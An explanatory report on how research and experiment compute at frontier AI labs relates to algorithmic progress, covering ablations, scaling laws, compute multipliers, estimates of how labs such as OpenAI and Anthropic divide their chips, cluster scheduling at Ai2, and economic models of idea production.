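# Research compute and the pace of algorithmic progress at frontier AI labs

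## The question and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They train these models in data centres full of specialised chips, and they use some of the same chips to test ideas for training the next model better. A good idea lets a lab reach the same result with less computing power, or a better result with the same amount. Such ideas account for a good part of AI's recent progress, alongside the growth of the data centres.

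The labs also compete to buy chips. A common argument for buying more is that they let a lab run more experiments and so find better ideas sooner. This may be wrong, or true only up to a point. A lab might have spare chips but too few people who know what to try. Its experiments might have to run one after another, so that extra chips save little time. Some people think a shortage of chips actually pushes labs to invent more.

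### Training runs and how to count them

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict text. A training run usually starts from random parameters. The computer feeds in a batch of text, measures the model's error in predicting each next token (a word or a piece of a word), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, called the loss, and moves on to the next batch. This stage is called pretraining. Labs follow it with further training, notably reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The large run that produces a model meant for release is called the final training run.

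The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Pretraining a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, a rule that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply in *Small-Scale Experiments*. SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, so pretraining it took about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

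Engineers also count chip-hours, one chip working for one hour. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) puts SmolLM3's main run at 384 chips for 30 days, or 276,480 chip-hours. Chip-hours are useful for budgeting, but some chips do more computing in an hour than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the final run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and about 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's chips were also more powerful, so the elevenfold gap in hours understates the gap in computing power.

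A lab uses part of its computing power to serve customers and the rest, called research compute, to develop models. Experiment compute is all research compute except what goes into final training runs, and labs use it to test ideas.

### How a lab tests an idea

Labs rarely use an idea in a final training run without testing it first, because a mistake there costs too much and intuition is a poor guide to what helps a language model. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific papers, which can make small models worse even though they look like ideal training material.

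A researcher with an idea, say a new way of arranging the model's layers, begins with an ablation. This means training one small model with the change and another without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two. The main test model in Hugging Face's playbook has about 1 billion parameters and takes a day and a half to train on eight chips, or 288 chip-hours, about a thousandth of SmolLM3's main run. Training the full-size model on less text also reduces the compute a test needs. Hugging Face's team did this for SmolLM3, using 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion, and ran more than 100 ablations over the model's development. The team recommends adding each change that helps to the baseline and testing the next change against the new baseline, so some tests have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

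One comparison at one small size is weak evidence about a model many times bigger. The researcher therefore trains models of several sizes and fits a curve to the results. Such a curve is a scaling law, and its most common form is

$$L = e + \frac{a}{p^{m}} + \frac{b}{d^{n}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *p* the number of parameters and *d* the number of training tokens. The term *e* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The researcher estimates *e* and the other constants from the small runs. With one curve for the old method and one for the new, the researcher can pick a target loss and read off how much compute each method needs to reach it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which the company's new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed for the same capabilities.

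Small runs are attractive because compute falls quickly with size. If parameters and tokens shrink by the same factor, compute shrinks by the square of that factor. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 runs at 34 million.

However, small errors in the fit grow as the researcher extends the curve to larger sizes. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) puts the useful range of its forecasts at about a factor of 100 in compute, for one set of models on one benchmark. Changes to the training data are even harder to judge from small runs, because models trained on different data may have the same loss but different abilities.

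That is why a lab makes a larger confirming run before it commits. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the OpenAI model, quotes the team as having had "a number of very large de-risking runs". A near-frontier experiment is a test whose size is a meaningful fraction of the largest training runs of its day. The research organisation Forethought uses 1% of a lab's compute as its example in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note on whether AI that automates AI research could keep speeding up without new hardware. A released model can also serve as the test for its successor. Fortune (2026) describes Meta's "scaling ladder", in which the company checks each generation before training a larger one.

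Changes that survive testing go into the final training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same loop of designing an improvement, writing the evaluations and infrastructure to test it at scale, and merging it into a core run. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can constrain the whole loop. Some problems appear only at full scale. Hugging Face, for example, had to restart SmolLM3's training after 1 trillion tokens. Ablations and debugging for the model took 161,280 chip-hours, more than half as many as the main run.

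### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less training compute, or more capability for the same compute. The name is a little misleading because much of the gain may come from better training data, so Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

The size of an improvement is its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls this "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a lab's recipe needs 300,000 chip-hours to score 70 on a test, and a researcher finds a change that cuts this to 100,000. The change has a multiplier of 3. The next year, the lab trains with the new recipe on 1.2 million chip-hours of the same chips. The old recipe would have needed 3.6 million to do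 as well. Compared with the original 300,000 chip-hours, the lab has 4 times the compute and 12 times the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by all the multipliers found so far.

Most multipliers are smaller than 3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Four improvements of 1.2 multiply to slightly more than 2 if they do not interfere with one another. According to Amodei, labs put the savings into smarter models and often spend more than before.

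Effective compute can mislead because it simplifies by treating a multiplier as the same at every size of run. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their multiplier changes with the size of the training run, usually growing with it. If the change in the example had a multiplier of 1.1 in a small test and 3 in the final run, a researcher who saw only the small test might well drop it. The case for large experiments depends largely on how common such improvements are. Ho mentions that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also mislead. The small model looks extremely efficient, but someone had to train the larger one first, and distillation alone does not make a higher level of capability possible.

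*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) distinguishes two uses of research compute that are easy to confuse, training compute (*C*) and experiment compute (*E*). It uses *A* for the accumulated multiplier, so effective compute is *A* × *C*. Using more chips in the final training run raises *C* even without new ideas. People disagree about how much a larger *E* speeds up the growth of *A*.

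### From rivalry to discovery in five links

The claim that the race for chips speeds up discovery is a chain, and it breaks if any link does.

1. Rivalry raises capital spending. The sums are very large, but labs might have spent nearly as much without rivals, since paying customers need chips too. In that case the race itself explains little.

2. Spending adds capacity. Money can drive up the price of chips instead of their number, and data centres take time to build. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the extrapolation adds a year of lead time for each further tenfold growth in a lab's stock of compute.

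3. Some of the capacity goes to research. Customers may absorb it instead. So may the final training run: Epoch expects that labs could keep training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the chips, and that would squeeze experiments.

4. Labs run more experiments. They won't if each experiment grows faster than the supply of chips. A lab with 4 times the chips, whose near-frontier experiments each need 5 times the compute, can run fewer of them than before. It may also lack the people to set up more tests, whatever their size.

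5. More experiments yield more usable discoveries. Researchers tend to test the promising ideas first, so the extra tests may go to worse ones. They may also duplicate each other. As the economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out, a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. And a discovery that fails at full size is not usable at all.

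### What it means for an input to bind

The sharpest disagreement is over what happens once researchers have the chips. Those who think compute is the limit argue that machine learning is an experimental science. Researchers can't work out by thought alone which changes will help, so the number of tests they can run sets the pace. Ideas also get harder to find, and each new one takes more testing than the last. On this view, extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. Hugging Face's remark that the main pretraining work takes only a handful of people, given enough compute, is consistent with this argument.

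The case for talent starts from the fact that small teams vary in skill. Researchers with good judgement pick the few experiments worth running, use smaller runs to get their answers and stop hopeless runs early. Forethought lists savings like these among its reasons to think that a great deal of skilled thought could substitute for compute. A shortage of talent can mean too few people to write code and look after experiments, which AI tools may relieve, or too few good ideas about what to try, which hiring more programmers may do little to fix.

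Serial time is the calendar time that must pass because one step needs the result of the step before it. Within a training run, each adjustment of the parameters builds on the previous one. Across a research programme, researchers use the results of this month's test to decide what is worth testing next month. Trammell argues that more chips let a lab run more streams of experiments side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten the time each stream takes.

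The argument from scarcity reverses the first view. A lab short of chips must find efficient methods or fall behind, while a lab that can improve its models by buying more compute has little reason to economise. DeepSeek, which built strong models under American limits on chip exports, is the usual example. Amodei disputes this example, arguing that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American labs and that the export limits were not the main cause of its innovations. In a milder version of the argument, scarcity changes what a lab invents without making it invent more.

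These views can each be partly right, because an input can limit progress a little or a lot. Suppose a lab makes ten equally valuable improvements a year, and then its experiment compute doubles while its staff stays the same. If it now makes nineteen a year, compute was limiting progress a lot, but if it makes only eleven, compute was hardly limiting it. If the lab had instead kept its original compute and doubled its number of equally good researchers, it might have made fourteen. Both inputs can limit progress at once, so the useful question is how much faster progress would go with more of one input and the others held fixed. Under the strong version of the scarcity argument, the lab would make fewer than ten improvements a year after getting more chips.

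The answer also depends on the size of the change. A lab might gain a lot from doubling its researchers but still hit a ceiling after a thousandfold increase. Forethought calls such a ceiling the "max speed", the fastest that AI software could improve with unlimited skilled thought and today's compute. Economists use production functions, formulas that turn inputs into output, to relate the effects of small changes to those of large ones. Time also matters, because a lab that suddenly gets more of one input may need a while to reorganise its work around it.

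### Where evidence can come from

The ideal test would give half of a set of matched research teams twice as many chips and count each team's usable discoveries a year later. Labs competing with each other have little reason to run such a test, so most of the evidence is indirect. In a 2025 article included in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's collection of its work on the subject, Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the related debate about self-accelerating AI research rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to make progress.

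Company accounts show what labs spend, but seldom how much of it goes to experiments. Economic models make the question precise, but they borrow key numbers from other industries, including manufacturing. How a lab divides its budget between chips and staff suggests what its managers find scarce, though managers can be wrong, and prices also affect the split. Engineers can establish how much extra chips shorten a single run, but this doesn't establish whether the run was worth doing.

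Historical trends cover the longest period, but compute, staff and algorithms all grew together, so it is hard to tell what caused what. Controlled training experiments can separate causes, but outside researchers usually have to run them far below the frontier. Records of individual inventions leave out most of the failures and whatever labs keep secret. Labs with few chips would make a good comparison group if they did not also learn from rivals with more. Researchers inside the big labs know the work at first hand, but some have an interest in getting more chips. Internal data from the labs bears most directly on the question, but the labs choose what to release, and their staff, tools and chips all change at the same time.

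## How much computing power reaches research

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. The first four together spent about $410 billion on capital goods in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Their plans for 2026, which Fortune listed in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, total as much as $740 billion, close to the $770 billion that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected from the trend.

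Some of this money goes not to chips but to leases and power contracts for future data centres and to the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Even so, capacity is growing faster than spending, because newer chips do more computing per dollar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud companies' capital spending grew about 70% in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of this capacity goes to companies other than the frontier labs.

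### What the labs rent and own

Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many of them the five best-supplied labs used for research, training and customers:

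| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of those then running. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and AI for images or biology.

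OpenAI's figure has the best evidence behind it. The company disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch used this to estimate the number of chips, based on the chips' specifications and a guess at the mix of chip models. OpenAI's disclosure probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add about 25%. For DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch had to guess what share of the parent company's chips each lab gets, which is why those ranges are so wide.

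OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and some of the companies they rent from are also their competitors. Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has therefore begun leasing data centres of its own, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle, since Epoch AI found that lenders had put up roughly $35 billion for Google-designed chips and $15.2 billion for data centres, backed by Anthropic's promised payments.

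According to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), those promises totaled more than $895 billion by November, mostly for infrastructure, with about half due before the end of 2030. Because the commitments cover years ahead, they give little idea of how much computing power Anthropic's researchers can use now.

### How labs divide their compute

The most detailed breakdown for a frontier lab is still Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's spending in 2024. It starts from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September and journalists later saw, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows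 how it separates training from research, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

Epoch then estimated what OpenAI's final training runs cost. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run near the middle of those ranges, with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, would cost about $350 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. The total for all models OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025 was about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D compute bill.

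Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by comparing it with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and is about 12% without that family of models. Z.ai's spending figure excludes the hardware it owns. The estimates are rough, but they would have to be badly wrong for final runs to account for most of the spending.

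Only part of the other nine tenths goes to experiments that test ideas. Labs also use that compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release. These shares also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because researchers debug, jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs. If experiments get half as much computation out of each dollar, final runs would account for about 18% of OpenAI's R&D computation instead of 10%.

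No comparable breakdown exists for a frontier lab after 2024. Final training runs probably still used a small share of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, because Epoch AI believes GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Epoch expected the next flagship model's final run to be larger again.

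For Anthropic, the evidence is better on the split between research and customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. Both numbers come from press reports of company projections made that December. Epoch inferred the second from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, treating the other 60% as the cost of serving customers.

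Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, gives more recent figures. It puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. This split is an estimate too, and it is in dollars, so chips rented short-term at a high price count for more than the same chips under an old contract. It also doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

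A month earlier, Anthropic had proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs report how they allocate compute, among other measures, so that the public could follow the speed of AI development. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company chose compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most inputs to research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12% in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

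Those percentages are of R&D compute only, and they don't show how much R&D compute Anthropic has or how much of it went to a final run that week. The week may also have been atypical, since a large training run can change every share when it starts or stops. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic warned against treating the safety share as a measure of effort because safety research often needs less compute than frontier training. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would let them check figures like these.

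### How fast experiment compute has grown

These sources support a rough estimate of OpenAI's R&D compute. About 74% of its compute spending went to R&D in 2024, and about half in 2025. Multiplying its year-end capacity by those shares gives about 280,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2024 and 870,000 at the end of 2025, a threefold rise. R&D compute spending rose from $5 billion to $9 billion, which suggests a smaller increase of 1.8-fold, or about 2.3-fold if chips became 30% more cost-effective, as they have in a typical year. Some gap is expected because spending covers the whole year, and a growing fleet is much bigger in December than on average.

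Experiment compute must have grown at nearly the same rate. Even if the share of OpenAI's R&D compute used for final runs rose from 10% to 20%, experiment compute would have grown about 2.7-fold.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and more than half of that, over $4.4 billion, went to R&D. That is at least 2.2 times the 2025 rate, or closer to 2.9 times if all the compute that didn't serve customers went to R&D. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more chips. If Anthropic paid 30% more for every chip, the computing power used for R&D grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.2.

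Compute per researcher is harder to estimate because the labs don't publish how many researchers they have. OpenAI would have had to triple its research staff in 2025 to keep compute per researcher constant. For Anthropic, *Private Company Research Note* puts total staff at 2,300 at the start of 2026 and about 3,000 three months later. This anonymous web page is a weak source, and its figures include salespeople and lawyers. Still, hiring at that pace for a year would nearly triple the staff, while Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). On those numbers, compute spending per employee rises by about 40% a year. So researchers at both labs probably have more compute each than a year earlier, but the increase is much smaller than the growth in the labs' total compute.

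### Whether compute is abundant

The labs have plenty of computing power by the standards of a few years ago. Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

However, experiments have grown along with the models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If near-frontier experiments grow at that rate and a lab's R&D compute only triples each year, the lab can run about a third fewer of them each year. It can still run three times as many experiments on models of a fixed size.

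Paying customers compete with research for chips. Axios judged in April 2026 that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, despite record spending. The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to serving customers rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025. At Anthropic, that share seems to have fallen from about 40% in 2025 to under a third in the first half of 2026, even as sales rose sharply. The two Anthropic figures come from different kinds of sources, so the fall may not be real, but there is no sign that serving customers displaced research at Anthropic.

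Prices also suggest that computing power is scarce. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to You's figures. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Rubio-Licht also attributes the much larger net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

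A lab can't order a large surplus of compute just to be safe. "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview quoted in *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (Phillips, 2026). He added that a lab that buys too little can't serve its customers. Labs therefore still have to ration compute, even though their supplies are growing fast.

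### How a lab rations a cluster

Anthropic's managers meet every day to divide compute among its uses, according to *Anthropic is Winning*, a newsletter post by podcastalpha that draws on the same interview. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, is the fullest recent account of how rationing works inside a research cluster. Ai2, a research institute that builds open models, has thousands of Nvidia chips, in clusters of 88 to 1,024, for about 150 researchers. That is far less than a frontier lab has. At any moment, Ai2's researchers have asked for two to three times as many chips as it has available.

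A program called a scheduler decides which jobs run. Researchers using Ai2's old scheduler labelled their jobs by priority, and it ran the most urgent ones first. Each team could also protect some of its jobs from interruption, up to a limit. Unprotected jobs ran on idle chips and were interrupted when someone else needed those chips.

Researchers soon learned to work around the rules. Eventually every scheduled job was labeled "HIGH", so the labels no longer distinguished between them, and lower-priority work got no time. Some researchers "squatted" on chips by running jobs that did nothing, because starting a new job took too long when they needed to fix a problem quickly. Engineers spent most of their support time negotiating to shut down protected jobs on machines that needed repair.

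Ai2 then gave important projects their own chips. This created a new kind of waste, because teams are ready to run experiments at different times, so one team's chips sat idle while another team waited.

The current system allocates shares of chip time instead of particular chips. Managers decide in advance what share each project should get, based on its likely impact, and divide it further among subprojects and researchers. The scheduler uses these shares to rank jobs as they arrive. If two projects are each entitled to half a cluster and one has nothing to run this week, the other can use the whole cluster. When the first project has work again, its jobs can go first until the balance is restored. Jobs also take turns on the chips, so a long one can't block everyone else.

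Ai2's queue is evidence that its researchers would use more chips, but not of how much they would discover with them. Researchers who don't pay for chip time have good reason to request a lot of it, and the least promising jobs in the queue may be worth very little. Ai2's account also matters for the spending figures, because a chip that somebody is squatting on counts as research compute in a lab's accounts even though nobody is using it to test ideas. Better management can get more experiments out of the same hardware.

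### How much the race adds to experiments

The five labs used about 38% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. If half of that computing power went to R&D, as at OpenAI, and nine tenths of the R&D part went to something other than final training runs, then about 17% of the world's AI computing power was available for experiments. Less generous assumptions give about 12%, and more generous ones about 28%. This inference is shaky because it assumes that the other three labs, which haven't published how they divide their computing power, divide it as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It also counts synthetic data, unreleased models and idle chips as experiments, so the share that tests new ideas must be lower.

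It is even less certain how much of this would exist without rivalry, since nobody has observed a frontier lab without rivals. Customers alone would justify much of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, including compute for research, so a monopolist with the same revenue could have afforded the same research. It would also have had reason to do that research, because better models attract new customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adds another motive unrelated to competitors, which is that a lab gains more from extra chips when AI tools let its researchers produce more ideas to test.

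Competition probably matters more for research compute than for the compute used to serve customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent nearly as much on R&D compute as it earned in revenue, and investors covered the losses. They might have been less willing to if rivals had not been pressing the company to move quickly. But competition can also cut research short. Epoch thinks market pressure led OpenAI to release GPT-5 without taking the extra time and using the extra compute needed for a larger training effort.

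Most of the capacity for serving customers would probably exist without a race, but the race likely accounts for a substantial, though unknown, share of experiment compute. It probably accounts for a smaller share of the different ideas that labs test, because some of the extra experiments repeat what a rival has already done.

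## Economic models of how compute and researchers combine

OpenAI's experiment compute nearly tripled in 2025, but its researchers didn't necessarily find ideas three times as fast. Estimating any speedup requires a model of how the rate of discovery depends on compute and researchers. Most economic work on AI research uses some version of a model that economists developed in the 1990s to explain the growth of national economies.

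### A production function for ideas

The model treats ideas as something that research produces, much as a factory produces cars:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of algorithms, which for an AI lab means the accumulated compute multiplier. *R* is research effort, which for the moment lumps researchers and experiment compute together, and *θ* is a constant that sets the units. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithm quality:

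$$g_A = \theta\, \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, because many of the extra researchers repeat work that others are already doing.

The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, doubling the quality of algorithms halves the percentage rate at which the same effort improves them. *β* reflects everything researchers have already discovered, whereas duplication comes from people working at the same time.

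Older growth models in effect set *β* to zero, so a country that doubled its researchers would grow faster forever. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that data from industrialised countries contradict this prediction, and proposed a modified model that fits the data. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, then studied individual technologies, the best-known case being Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

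In a draft with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) reported that growth per researcher fell by 6.8% a year in chips, by about 5% in crop yields and by around 10% in the average firm. Chip density grew by 35% a year, and research effort had to grow by about 7% a year to sustain that rate, so *β* for chips is 7/35, or 0.2, if there is no duplication. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives values of *β* of about 3 for the whole American economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

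A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling must add another 32 million times the original density, so it unsurprisingly takes more people than the first did. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for AI labs. Compute multipliers compound, so the relevant measure is how much work it takes to cut a lab's compute needs by another third, rather than by another fixed number of chip-hours.

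### Why a one-off jump fades

Taking logarithms of the growth equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

where *g_R* is the growth rate of research effort. When algorithms improve slowly, the right-hand side is positive and progress speeds up. When they improve quickly, researchers use up ideas faster than effort grows, and progress slows down. It settles where the two terms cancel:

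$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R$$

The long-run pace of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its level. A lab that kept its effort constant would improve its algorithms more and more slowly.

Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1, and a lab's research effort and algorithm quality both triple every year. One day the lab doubles its effort, on top of the usual growth. The pace of progress doubles at once. It then starts to fall back, and a formula in Jones's 2021 paper gives the time it takes to fall halfway:

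$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\beta g^{*}} \ln\!\left(\frac{g_0 + g^{*}}{g_0}\right)$$

The lasting growth rate *g\** is ln 3, or about 1.1 a year, and the starting rate *g₀* is twice that, so the half-life is 4.4 months. The lab's algorithms eventually go back to improving threefold every year, but they stay twice as good as they would have been, which is a permanent lead of about seven and a half months. A permanently faster pace would require effort to grow more than threefold every year.

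In slower fields a jump takes much longer to wear off. With a lasting growth rate of 1% and a starting rate of 2%, Jones's half-lives are 14 years if *β* is 3 and 203 years if *β* is 0.2.

The example also assumes that the lab uses only its own ideas. Jones warns against applying the model to single countries because places like Luxembourg and Singapore grow mostly through ideas from elsewhere. Labs also learn from each other, by hiring each other's staff and reading each other's papers, so rivals would pick up some of the extra discoveries and the lead would shrink. The equation probably fits the industry better than it fits any one company.

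A long record of steady growth determines only the ratio *λ*/*β*. If both exponents were 0.5, the ratio would still be 1, but doubling the effort would at first raise the pace to only 1.4 times its previous level. The boost would also last longer, with a half-life of nearly a year, and would eventually put the lab just as far ahead. Historical trends can therefore support an estimate of the eventual effect of extra effort while leaving its effect over the next few months uncertain.

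### Compute as the only input

The simplest way to apply the model to AI is to set research effort equal to experiment compute, as Parker Whitfill and two co-authors do in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

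In one model, the time horizon of AI agents depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency (*A*) and training compute (*C*). The model also has *A* growing at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experiment compute (*E*). If experiments and final training runs each take a steady share of a lab's R&D compute, the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of R&D compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. On that path, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

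If compute is the only input, hiring more or better researchers, or giving them AI assistants, does not affect algorithmic progress, and AI could not speed up its own development without new chips. The co-authors acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, and defend it as plausible and convenient. Their experiment compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the time horizon rises fairly steadily with training compute. This is evidence about how *C* affects the time horizon, but it doesn't test the assumption about how *E* affects *A*.

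An appendix adds researchers to the model, with about two thirds of the weight, and sets *λ*/*β* to 0.95. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute also contributes through the final training run. It is much larger for algorithmic progress alone. Suppose experiment compute triples each year while staff grows 1.6-fold, the rate the appendix uses for OpenAI. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows algorithmic progress by about 27%, compared with 50% in the compute-only version.

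### Adding the researchers

A model with two inputs needs a rule for how far one can make up for the other. The usual choice is this function:

$$R = \left[\,w E^{\rho} + (1-w) L^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*E* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, both measured relative to today, so 1 means no change. The weight *w* determines how much compute matters at the present mix, and the exponent *ρ* determines how easily one input replaces the other. Many economists prefer to quote the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), and Whitfill and Wu (2025) write the function that way in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab will raise its compute per researcher by *σ* per cent. The formula is called the constant-elasticity function because it assumes that *σ* is the same whatever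 mix of inputs the lab has.

If *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of either can produce any amount of research effort. For instance, a large staff can design experiments so carefully that it needs very few. If *σ* is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and holding one fixed limits how much research effort a lab can get by adding more of the other. If *σ* is zero, a lab needs compute and researchers in a fixed proportion, and any surplus chips are useless.

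On the border between substitutes and complements, where *σ* is exactly 1 and *ρ* is 0, the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$R = E^{w} L^{1-w}$$

In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights on compute and researchers, multiplying compute by 100 while the number of researchers stays fixed multiplies research effort by 10. Research effort has no ceiling as compute grows, but each addition helps less than the one before. "Complements" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where the word would also cover the Cobb-Douglas case because extra compute makes every researcher more productive.

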